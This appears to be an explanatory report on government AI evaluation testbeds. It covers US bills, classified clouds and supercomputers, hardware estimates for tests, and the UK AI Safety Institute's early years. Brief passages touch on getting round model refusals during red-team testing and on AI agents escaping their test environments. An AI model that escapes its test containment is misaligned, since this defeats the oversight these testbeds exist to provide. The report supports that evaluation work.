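# What a government AI evaluation testbed consists of

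## What a government AI testbed is and what the bills would fund

A testbed is a facility or arrangement for testing a technology under controlled conditions, so that others can repeat the test and compare results. Engineers use testbeds for jet engines, power grids and mobile networks. Governments have begun to build them for AI, mainly to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Officials hope to use them to learn, ideally before a model goes on sale, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a water company's control system or design a nuclear device.

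Several bills in the US Congress would set up testbeds or pay for parts of them. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, has the broadest definition: a "facility or mechanism, virtual or otherwise" equipped for rigorous, transparent and replicable testing, including of AI systems. Under this definition, a testbed doesn't need its own building. A contract that lets one agency run tests on another agency's computers would qualify, and so would a software package on rented cloud servers. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 1633, uses "facility or mechanism" without "virtual or otherwise", though "mechanism" alone probably covers virtual testbeds.

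Commerce and Energy are the departments that matter most in the American case. The Department of Commerce contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency, which houses the government's AI testing centre. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. The Department of Energy has the national laboratories, with their supercomputers and nuclear weapons scientists. Much of the bills' text on testbeds concerns how Commerce can use Energy's resources.

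### What a capability evaluation measures

In ordinary product testing, the maker of a customer-service chatbot specifies what it should do, and testers check that it does so under the conditions they expect in normal use. In a capability evaluation, testers try to find the most a model can do, including things its developer never intended, so they have no such specification to check against. They act like a determined and skilful user: they rephrase questions, give the model tools, let it try many times, and often ask the developer for a version without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. They don't count a refusal as a pass, because the model may still have the knowledge and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

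Testers therefore learn more from a model's success than from its failure. If a model breaks into a test network, they know it can break into that network, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with their prompts, tools and budget. For biology and chemistry, they often care less about the model's own score than about uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with other available resources such as a search engine. To measure uplift, they need a comparison group of people, which takes time.

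The bills mix the two kinds of testing. S. 1633 concerns AI systems that federal agencies use. Most of the qualities it lists for measurement, such as reliability, privacy and data bias, are ones a careful buyer would check, but the list also includes "capability". S. 3952 prioritizes security and names autonomous offensive cyber capabilities and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

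### The parts of a working testbed

A government that wants to run capability evaluations on frontier models needs seven things:

- Computing. A frontier model runs on servers full of specialised chips, and one evaluation can involve many thousands of runs.
- Secure space, meaning rooms and closed networks in which people can handle secrets, whether the government's or the developer's.
- Laboratories. Some answers about biology or chemistry need a check at the bench, in a wet lab where staff handle real materials.
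- Access to the model, either over a connection to the developer's servers or through a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Legal cover: a contract that settles who may see what and who owns the results. The standard US form for joint work with a federal laboratory is the cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA.
- Cleared staff, whom the government has vetted for access to secrets and who also know enough virology, weapons physics or hacking to judge an answer.
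- Test software, which puts the tasks to the model, records what it does, scores the result and keeps the model away from systems outside the test.

Having more of one part of a testbed does not make up for lacking another. For example, a weapons physicist with every clearance can ask a model only unclassified questions if the model is not inside the classified network.

### Classification levels and secure rooms

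Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets out three levels of classified information. Officials mark information Confidential if a leak would be likely to damage national security, Secret if the likely damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. Intelligence agencies further restrict sensitive compartmented information, which is material that could expose their sources and methods. Even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval to see it. At every level, a reader must have both a clearance and a need to know.

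Nuclear weapons information has its own law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about weapon design Restricted Data from the moment it exists, without any official's decision. Lawyers call this "born secret", and some doubt how far it can bind private citizens. This matters for AI testing because a model that has read only public text might still combine it into a correct and sensitive design detail. The transcript could then be Restricted Data, and so could the tester's note that the answer was right. Testers who expect such answers therefore have to start on a system approved to hold Restricted Data.

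These rules require secure rooms, the best known of which is the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. Its builders follow standards under Intelligence Community Directive 705, which cover walls and doors that resist or reveal a break-in, soundproofing, alarms, access control and, where the risk calls for it, shielding against stray electronic signals. Staff leave their phones outside. An accrediting official approves each room separately. Rooms for Secret material follow less strict rules. For AI testing, building the room is easier than equipping the classified network behind it. A terminal in a SCIF is of little use for testing a frontier model unless that network has enough AI chips and a copy of the model to run on them.

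### One model's path through a test

Suppose a developer is some weeks from releasing a new model and agrees to a government test. The sequence here is a composite, and real tests skip steps or run them at the same time.

The developer and the agency first sign a legal agreement on which version of the model the testers get, how long they keep it, who may read the results and what the developer may see of the questions. The developer then provides the model in one of two ways. It can give the testers a connection to its own servers, which is quick and lets it keep the weights, but this sends the questions to the company's machines and so can't be used for classified questions. Or it can hand over the weights, which engineers load on government computers or in a classified part of a commercial cloud. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer, so the government must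 then guard one of the company's most valuable assets.

The engineers then check that their copy works properly, usually by running a few public tests and comparing scores with the developer's. A badly configured copy would make the model look weaker than it is and falsely reassure people. Next, test software sends the model sets of questions and scores the answers. For hacking tasks, it gives the model a simulated network to attack, closed off from the real internet. The computing bill comes from this stage, because a model that works on a task for hours uses far more computing power than one that answers a question.

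Specialists use automated scores to decide where to look. Staff with security clearances question the model in a secure room, following up on answers that seem close to something they know from classified work. If the model produces a laboratory procedure and nobody can tell from reading it whether it would work, a wet lab can test a safe version. That may take weeks or months, which is long compared with a model's release schedule.

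The report usually needs more than one version. Agencies with the right clearances can read the full findings. The developer needs enough detail to fix its safeguards, but some of the people fixing them may have no clearance. The public may get a summary or nothing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would let the centre's director decide whether to publish an evaluation.

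### What the Senate bills would supply

Congress pays for programmes in two stages. An authorisation act sets up a programme and may name a sum for it, but only an appropriations act provides the money. A programme authorised at $20 million a year may therefore receive less, or nothing. For fiscal year 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the NIST centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

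The TEST AI Act authorises no money. Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced it on 7 May 2025 with Marsha Blackburn, Dick Durbin, Jim Risch and Peter Welch. The bill would have NIST run a pilot programme of testbeds, in coordination with the Secretary of Energy, to find out whether testbeds are a good way to develop measurement standards. The Departments of Commerce and Energy would have 180 days to sign a memorandum giving NIST access to Energy's resources, personnel and facilities, "as determined by the Secretary of Energy". In his office's announcement, *Risch, Luján Introduce Legislation to Improve AI Testing and Evaluation Systems* (2025), Risch pointed to the Idaho National Laboratory, in his own state, as a place with the necessary skills. Four of the five sponsors lead the Senate's caucus for the national laboratories, which partly explains why the bill uses the laboratories and creates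 no new institution.

The deadlines in S. 1633 are tight. After the memorandum, Commerce would have 90 days to appoint a working group of at most ten members, which would then have a year to write a strategy. The testbeds must follow that strategy and exist within two years of enactment. If each step takes the full time allowed, the strategy would be ready 635 days after enactment, leaving NIST about three months to build the testbeds. The director would then report to Congress on several matters, including the funding the work needs.

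S. 3952 describes in much more detail how a testbed would operate. Senators Todd Young, Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and John Hickenlooper introduced it on 26 February 2026. Section 101 would put the NIST centre into law. Section 102 would give the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology and the Secretary of Energy one year to set up a joint testbed programme. This would bring together the national laboratories, other federal laboratories, NIST, private companies and the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme from 2024 that gives academic researchers access to computing and data. The testbed programme would end seven years after enactment.

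Section 102 would require the two officials to use existing solutions "to the maximum extent practicable", and would let them use a programme that was already running the day before the act took effect. They must develop automated and reproducible tests where practicable, work out how much computing the tests need, look for ways to reduce it, and design tests for high, medium and low amounts of computing. For security work, they may set up classified testbeds or use existing ones, at the national laboratories if necessary. They must also consider whether their tests suit models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which could help somebody design a pathogen. Developers may volunteer their models for testing but are not required to. Section 103 would let the same programme support materials science that uses autonomous laboratories and robots, though this work has little to do with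 dangerous capabilities.

Under Section 104 of S. 3952 as introduced, NIST would have to reimburse the Department of Energy, under an agreement, for any computers, testbeds or experts it lends, and Commerce could not spend Energy's money. Yet Title I, which contains the whole testbed programme, authorises no money for these reimbursements. "The Secretary" could waive reimbursement if the missions of the Department of Commerce required it, but a national laboratory that provided free computer time would need another source of money to cover it. The size of the testbed would therefore depend on what NIST could spare from other appropriations.

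The provisions for evaluating the programme are also weak. After three years, the two departments would assess how much it had encouraged collaboration and partnerships, and how it had affected the use of AI in government and business. Neither measure covers the accuracy of the tests, so a testbed could do well on both and still miss a dangerous model.

### What the House texts would supply

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is behind both House texts. The larger is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft he wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Sections 401 to 403 repeat the testbed programme of S. 3952 with small changes, keeping its one-year deadline, seven-year life and duty to reimburse the laboratories. The draft explicitly allows the Secretary of Commerce to waive the reimbursement,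 which the Secretary's own department would owe. It also authorises $100 million a year for the NIST centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, ten times the centre's 2026 ceiling. That money would have to cover the centre's own evaluations, new transparency rules for developers and a licensing system for private auditors, and none of it is set aside for the testbed programme. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers, up to the amount of its costs. Its statutory basis would lapse after three years, four years before the testbed programme's.

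H.R. 9363 is narrower and has advanced further in Congress. The substitute text of 22 June 2026 would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in NIST within 60 days. The center would get a director within three months and a definition of the AI systems it covers within 180 days. The director would set up a process for developers to volunteer for evaluations, "classified or unclassified", of risks to national or economic security. The substitute authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The section expires five years after enactment, so if the bill became law at the end of 2026, the section would lapse a few months into fiscal year 2032.

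H.R. 9363 does not provide for a testbed, computers or rooms. The director must consult the Secretaries of Energy and Defense and the intelligence agencies, but the bill does not oblige any of them to lend a machine or a classified network. The centre, with $20 million a year, would have to negotiate for those. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" when the House Science Committee took up the bill. He offered an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right figure. The chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money. The amount will probably change if the bill advances, but a larger sum would not by itself add a testbed or require other agencies to share their equipment.

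### Which parts the bills leave out

The comparison below covers each text's provisions on testbeds and on the NIST centre.

| Part | S. 1633 | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 substitute | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Energy's "resources", through a memorandum | National laboratories' computers, for reimbursement | Unmentioned | As in S. 3952 |
| Secure space | Unmentioned | New or existing classified testbeds | Unmentioned, despite classified evaluations | As in S. 3952 |
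| Laboratories | Energy's facilities | National and federal laboratories; no biological wet lab by name | NIST's own, for standards work | National and federal laboratories; no biological wet lab by name |
| Access to models | Unmentioned | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Legal cover | Unmentioned | Confidentiality clause | Confidentiality clause | Confidentiality clause |
| Cleared staff | Outside experts; no clearances | Laboratories' experts; no clearances | Up to 15 special hires; no clearances | Special hires without that cap; no clearances |
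| Test software | Measurement standards only | Automated, reproducible tests | Measurement research only | As in S. 3952 |

No column includes security clearances, although three of the four texts anticipate classified testing. The drafters may have assumed that the national laboratories would supply cleared staff along with the computers. That is reasonable for nuclear specialists, but less so for software engineers who know how to get the best out of a frontier model. The two longer texts also call for tests of biological threats, but neither provides a laboratory to check whether a model's advice would work.

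Another omission is how to keep the model inside its test environment. Cantwell addressed this in October 2026 in a set of principles for AI legislation, which would have NIST write standards on the danger of agents escaping their test environments, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her framework, which has no legislative text, would also subject frontier models to continuous testing by government and outside groups, whereas the bill she co-sponsored in February proposed a voluntary programme.

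### Where the bills stand

None of the four texts appears to have become law by early December 2026, though the latest dated evidence on each is some months older. In July the bill tracker PRIA still listed S. 1633, the *TEST AI Act of 2025*, as introduced, with no roll call votes. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and in October Roll Call still described it as a bill that "would codify" the centre. By then the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on his own AI bill without Cantwell.

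The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on 25 June, and Obernolte spoke then of settling the funding before a vote of the full House. The Great American AI Act came out on 4 June as a 269-page draft for public comment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). Part of that draft became a stand-alone bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill covers transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Those subjects come from the draft's first title, while the testbed programme was in the fourth.

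Any of these bills that has not passed by the end of the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the executive branch has gone ahead with classified testing under a June 2026 executive order, mostly using computers, laboratories and agreements it already had.

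## The classified computing government already had, and frontier models on it since 2024

Two parts of the US government had large classified computers long before officials wanted to test frontier models in secret. The nuclear weapons laboratories had supercomputers for simulating warheads, and the intelligence agencies rented a cloud that Amazon had built for them. Both now run frontier models, mostly for ordinary work. Evaluations can use the same buildings and chips but have different requirements.

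### The weapons laboratories' machines

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. Since then, scientists at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories have relied on simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has bought them some of the world's fastest computers. Cleared staff run these machines in guarded buildings, on networks that can carry Restricted Data. Livermore's Sierra, which joined a classified network in 2019, had more than 17,000 graphics processors, the same general type of chip that runs AI models.

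Even so, Sierra would have been poorly suited to running a frontier model. Weapons scientists queue a simulation and collect the result later, whereas a language model has to stay loaded in memory to answer questions as they arrive. Each of Sierra's processors also had only 16 gigabytes of memory, so engineers would have had to spread a large modern model over dozens of them. Before 2023, the laboratories had the site, power supply, guards and network, but they still needed newer chips and different software.

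### The CIA's deal with Amazon

In 2011 the heads of the intelligence agencies argued over whether to build a shared cloud themselves or buy one. They could have afforded to build it, since they spent about $8 billion on information technology in 2013, according to Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014), but they worried about falling behind commercial technology. "We decided we needed to buy innovation," a former intelligence official told Nextgov.

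The CIA asked for bids for the cloud in mid-2012 and rewrote its request after Microsoft and AT&T protested that it was too narrow. In early 2013 it gave Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company, a contract for up to $600 million and up to ten years. IBM protested, and the Government Accountability Office sided with IBM. Amazon then sued, and in October a federal judge let the original award stand. The cloud was due to open to all 17 intelligence agencies in the summer of 2014.

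Nextgov described the result as "a public cloud built on private premises". Amazon owned and maintained the hardware, the agencies kept it behind their own firewall, and each agency paid for what it used. Amazon could bring improvements from its commercial cloud to the secret one, and AI models arrived the same way a decade later.

The National Security Agency launched its own cloud in 2013. Amazon opened a region for Secret work in 2017, according to AWS. In December 2021 it announced a second Top Secret region, more than 1,000 miles from the first in northern Virginia, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021). By then the CIA had also signed a larger contract with several suppliers. Google confirmed that it was one of them, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*.

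### What a classified cloud region is

A cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as a unit. The provider builds a classified region to nearly the same design as a commercial one, but the two differ in who can enter, who else uses the machines and what connects to them.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the military's networks, sets the rules for cloud providers handling military data up to the Secret level in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). At the Secret level, the provider must reserve servers, storage and management systems for federal agencies and keep them in a building approved for classified work. The agencies may share this hardware, with only software separating them. An agency that wants to test models can therefore rent space on the same hardware as an army logistics system and doesn't need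 its own data centre.

Operators of a Secret cloud region must be US citizens who have passed at least the background investigation for a Secret clearance. Those whose work could do wider damage need a deeper investigation. The company must have at least five people who have passed the deeper investigation, so that someone can attend sensitive meetings with the government. Cleaners without an investigation need an escort. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, its Secret cloud runs from three regions more than 500 miles apart, is operated by cleared US citizens, and connects directly to SIPRNet, the military's Secret network. AWS describes a similar arrangement for its Top Secret cloud, with "complete physical and network isolation".

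The region has no internet connection, so engineers can't download anything into it. For years, military software teams burned files onto CDs and carried them across, a method nicknamed "sneaker-net". *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes a faster route that DISA approved for its own software developers. It uses a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway between networks of different classification. AWS divides these gateways into one-way transfer devices, which let data flow in a single direction, and data guards, which check what passes against a set of rules.

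The size of a model is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A one-terabyte model would fill about 1,400 CDs, but a gateway passing ten gigabits a second could move it in 13 minutes. The software around the model probably takes longer, because security staff have to check the program that runs it, the drivers for the chips and many supporting libraries. They can scan that code for known threats, but they can't determine how a model will behave by scanning the trillion numbers it consists of.

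Taking results out is harder than bringing a model in. Someone with the authority to classify documents has to read each transcript before it can go to the developer, and an evaluation produces thousands of them.

### Impact Levels and approval

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by Impact Level, which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. Level 2 covers public or nearly public information. Level 4 covers unclassified information that the law protects, and Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified data, including that of national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified Secret. The department merged Levels 1 and 3 into neighbouring levels years ago.

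Officials and companies also speak of Impact Level 7, but DISA's guide, which stops at Secret, doesn't define it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". Intelligence agencies approve Top Secret systems under a separate rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503.

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals before a military office can use it. DISA first assesses the service and grants a provisional authorization for a given level. An official in that office then decides whether to accept the remaining risk for the particular use and, if so, grants an authority to operate. DISA's approval covers only that service, not the company or the building, so an AI service needs its own approval even when it runs on a cloud that already has one.

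Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, went through this process one level at a time. It got its main approval for unclassified federal work in September 2024. Approvals for Top Secret and Secret followed in early 2025, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft already had classified clouds, but it could not offer the service widely on them until officials had assessed the service itself.

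A testing agency that rents space in one of these clouds would benefit from DISA's approval, but its own official would still have to accept the risk of running an unreleased model, perhaps with tools for attacking a simulated network, on hardware that other agencies also use. Officials who usually approve office software may need persuading.

A system approved for one classification level also isn't approved for model answers classified at a higher one. DISA treats classified information on a system not approved for it as a data spill. Staff must report the spill at once, destroy the encryption keys for the affected data, and clear any copies in backups and in the memory of running machines. A successful test in a Secret region could cause a spill if the model worked out something Top Secret. Tests on nuclear topics are harder to host because a Secret region isn't automatically approved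 for Restricted Data, and NNSA opened the first cloud with department-wide approval for such data only in June 2026.

### The first models in classified clouds

Microsoft was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government computing, in May 2024. The model was based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and served US intelligence agencies from a cloud with no internet connection, Fortune (2024) reported. The agencies wanted help with the growing amount of classified material they have to read. Microsoft had spent 18 months on the work, which included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*.

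Anthropic, the developer of Claude, followed in late 2024 and became the first major AI laboratory with its own deal for classified military networks. It lacked a classified data centre and long experience of defence contracts, but its partners Amazon and Palantir had both. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and owned the classified cloud. Palantir, a defence software company, offered Claude inside the systems it already ran for military and spy agencies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* traces this head start to the 2013 deal with Amazon. Anthropic has said that the military used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and conduct cyberwarfare.

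Google sells a version of its cloud that runs on the customer's own premises without an internet connection, and in 2025 it announced that its Gemini models could run there. Much less is public about which agencies use Gemini for classified work, or what they use it for.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Microsoft would help install it, and researchers at Livermore and Sandia would also have access, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

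Venado began in 2024 as an unclassified machine for research on subjects such as materials and disease. It has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. Los Alamos National Laboratory moved it to a classified network in 2025 and announced on 28 August that the machine was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory listed the planned uses as national security science, including the ageing of plutonium and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats" (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

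Unlike the cloud regions, Venado belongs to the government, and the people around it know weapons physics. It's also close to what an evaluator would want, with thousands of suitable chips, a classified network and a frontier model already installed. Los Alamos had worked with OpenAI before on assessing its models. But the laboratory presented Venado as a shared research tool, and three laboratories must share its time.

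### The Pentagon's agreements of 2026

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later. The seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. All eight have approval for Impact Levels 6 and 7. Some provide models, some provide computing and some provide both.

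Breaking Defense noted that the announcement gave no prices or arrival dates for the models, and some of the companies were still settling details. The agreements therefore show which companies may bring AI in, but not which models were running that day.

Anthropic was not on the list. It had refused to drop contract terms prohibiting the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Replacing Claude took months. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Users of Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence and planning operations, had switched to newer versions of ChatGPT and to Grok, according to *DOD poised to move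 all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake in relying on a single model, whoever supplied it. A testing agency that relied on the military's installed copies would have the same problem, because a contract dispute unrelated to testing could cut off its access to a leading model.

### Why a model in daily use is not a testbed

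Nearly all of these installations exist so that staff can use the models in their work. The Pentagon said the May agreements were for "lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, 2026). The main publicly known exception is NNSA's testing of models for nuclear risk.

An office that uses a model every day wants a finished version that behaves predictably and can use an older one, while evaluators want the version the developer is about to release, and often a second one without refusal training. The military's copies may also differ from the public ones because companies adapt some of them for government, so a score on an adapted copy wouldn't necessarily apply to the public model.

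An analyst can work through a chat window, but evaluators need an API, a connection through which their own software can send thousands of tasks and record every step of the replies. Without an API or some equivalent on the server itself, they would have to type in each question by hand. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, offers chat but no API, according to an official quoted by Vincent in September 2026. "There's no API access to GenAI.mil. I can't build agents," the official said. Classified systems may well be better equipped, but an announcement that a model is "available" on one doesn't establish that evaluators can connect their software to it.

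Evaluators also use computing less steadily than office staff do. Office staff send short questions throughout the working day, and a provider can plan for that. A test needs a lot of computing for a few days or weeks, then none until the next model arrives.

### How much hardware one test needs

A worked example shows the scale. All its figures are illustrative, because developers rarely publish the size of their models, and how fast the models run varies a lot with the software.

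Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights, and that each takes one byte. The weights then fill one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. Engineers want all of it in the fast memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and Microsoft has installed H200s in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, according to Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities*. Servers usually hold eight of them:

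8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The model fits, with 128 gigabytes left over, but the server needs that spare memory to store intermediate results for all the text the model is working with. If these take 100 kilobytes per token (a word or part of a word), the spare memory holds about 1.3 million tokens. That is enough for a dozen simultaneous attempts if each keeps 100,000 tokens in view, but for only one if it keeps a million. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the same model wouldn't fit on the server.

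Now suppose the test has 1,000 tasks, the model tries each one ten times, and each attempt takes a million tokens. A million tokens is plausible for an agent that spends hours trying to break into a simulated network, though it would be a lot for a quiz question.

1,000 × 10 × 1,000,000 = 10 billion tokens

If the server produces 2,000 tokens a second across all the attempts it is running, the test takes five million seconds, or about 58 days. This estimate treats every token as if the model had to write it. Models read text faster than they write it, so a test with long documents and short answers would finish sooner.

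More servers shorten the wait in proportion. Testers can also cut the number of attempts. With one attempt at each task, the test needs only a billion tokens.

| Servers | Accelerators | Ten attempts per task | One attempt per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 58 days | 5.8 days |
| 9 | 72 | 6.4 days | 15 hours |
| 20 | 160 | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

A test that uses less computing misses more of what a model can do. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on any one attempt, ten independent attempts give it about a 40% chance of at least one success. Testers who make only one attempt would usually record the task as beyond the model, although an attacker who kept trying could succeed. S. 3952, the Senate bill that would have the government design tests for high, medium and low amounts of computing, would bring this trade-off into every classified evaluation.

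### Sharing classified hardware

None of these quantities is large by industry standards. A developer could find 160 accelerators for three days without much trouble. But in a classified region, testers can use only the machines already inside, and they compete with analysts who have urgent work. If daily users took half the capacity of the single server in the example, the test would take almost four months.

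Adding machines is slow and hard to reverse. New hardware has to go into an approved building, and DISA's rules restrict the reuse of Secret storage devices for less sensitive work. An agency therefore can't easily borrow commercial servers for two weeks and return them. It has to buy servers that will sit idle between tests, or persuade other users to give up some of their computing time.

The laboratories have enough computing for serious tests, as Venado illustrates. Suppose that each of its superchips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, the smaller of the two sizes that NVIDIA has sold. Sixteen of them would hold a copy of the example model with memory left over, and the whole machine would hold 160 copies. If each copy ran at the same 2,000 tokens a second, Venado could finish the ten-attempt test in about nine hours, or in three and a half days on a tenth of the machine. Evaluators need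 a firm promise from the laboratories that they can use a share of this computing at short notice in the weeks before a model comes out. An agreement that merely allows access wouldn't guarantee that.

MeriTalk reported that Amazon now rents separate space in its Secret region to defence contractors, research institutions and other organisations in the government's industrial security programme. A private evaluator may be able to use this space instead of building a classified data centre, though it would first need cleared staff and approval to handle secrets.

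### The delay before a new model arrives

Models have been reaching classified systems faster. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft's version for the intelligence agencies arrived about 14 months later. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Los Alamos announced a little over four months later that the model was running on Venado. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by then. GPT-5.2 went on sale in Microsoft's commercial cloud on 11 December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and reached the Secret and Top Secret clouds 35 days later, on 15 January 2026 (Microsoft, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure*, 2026).

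Three OpenAI models on different systems are weak evidence of a trend, but the improvement makes sense. In 2024 Microsoft had to build the whole environment, whereas by 2026 it was adding a model to a service that officials had already approved.

Unclassified deployments can also run late. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join the unclassified GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*) described as months of security testing.

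A 35-day wait is a minor nuisance for an analyst, but an evaluator who hopes to find dangers before the public gets a model needs access before release. If testers had received GPT-5.2 on the day it reached the classified clouds and then run the 58-day test on one server, they would have finished 93 days after the commercial launch.

The 35 days reflect when Microsoft chose to offer a finished product to government customers, and are probably not a technical minimum. A developer could send a model into a classified region before its launch if the contracts and hardware were ready. At least one agency seems to have had a frontier model early. According to Breaking Defense, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in May 2026, when it was not yet on public sale. At the time, the administration was trying to ban Anthropic from government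 work.

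## How Britain built an evaluation institute from nothing, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023 the British ministry in charge of testing frontier models had one researcher who specialised in them. By 2026 its institute, UK AISI, had more than 100 technical staff and was testing leading American companies' models before release. Other countries have used the institute as a template for similar bodies, but it still has no legal right to see any company's model.

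### One researcher and £100 million

The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and gave it £100 million, according to Computer Weekly (2023). A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which employed about 1,500 civil servants. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June. DSIT's only frontier AI researcher at the time was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to join and had three years of experience in the field, according to the first progress report from the renamed Frontier AI Taskforce (2023).

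Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the science secretary, Michelle Donelan. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, came straight from running the prime minister's domestic private office. These links probably helped when the taskforce needed something from another department, but it still had to follow the usual rules. The science department's most senior official answered for the taskforce's spending, the Treasury applied its normal controls, and appointees had to follow the department's policy on conflicts of interest.

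Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October (Hogarth, 2023). This measure is crude because it doesn't show how many researchers there were or how much of their time they gave the government. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research in the months before an international summit in November. By the following February, the AI Safety Institute (2024) counted two dozen researchers with more than 165 years of combined experience, an average of about seven years each.

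Other early recruits came from outside the universities. Jade Leung had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Rumman Chowdhury ran Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI for social harms. The first team also included people who had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft.

Outside specialists supplied skills the taskforce did not yet have, so the government could begin designing tests before it had hired a full team. ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on hacking risks, and the research organisation RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific also signed up. The taskforce had 11 such partners by the end of October 2023, and its successor had 22 by February 2024.

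### The taskforce becomes an institute

On 7 September 2023 the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce's researchers formed the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Policy officials in the department kept the taskforce's other work, such as finding uses for AI in public services.

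The founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the job of reducing surprise "from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute would test models for dangerous capabilities, harm to society, weak safeguards and any tendency to escape human control. It would also do research and share what it learned. It would not be a regulator, and it would not certify a model as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

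In the same document, ministers promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed that much. Most new government teams get funding for a much shorter period. A researcher thinking of leaving a company could therefore expect the job to outlast the summit, and probably the government that created it. Sunak's party lost power in July 2024, and the new Labour government kept the institute.

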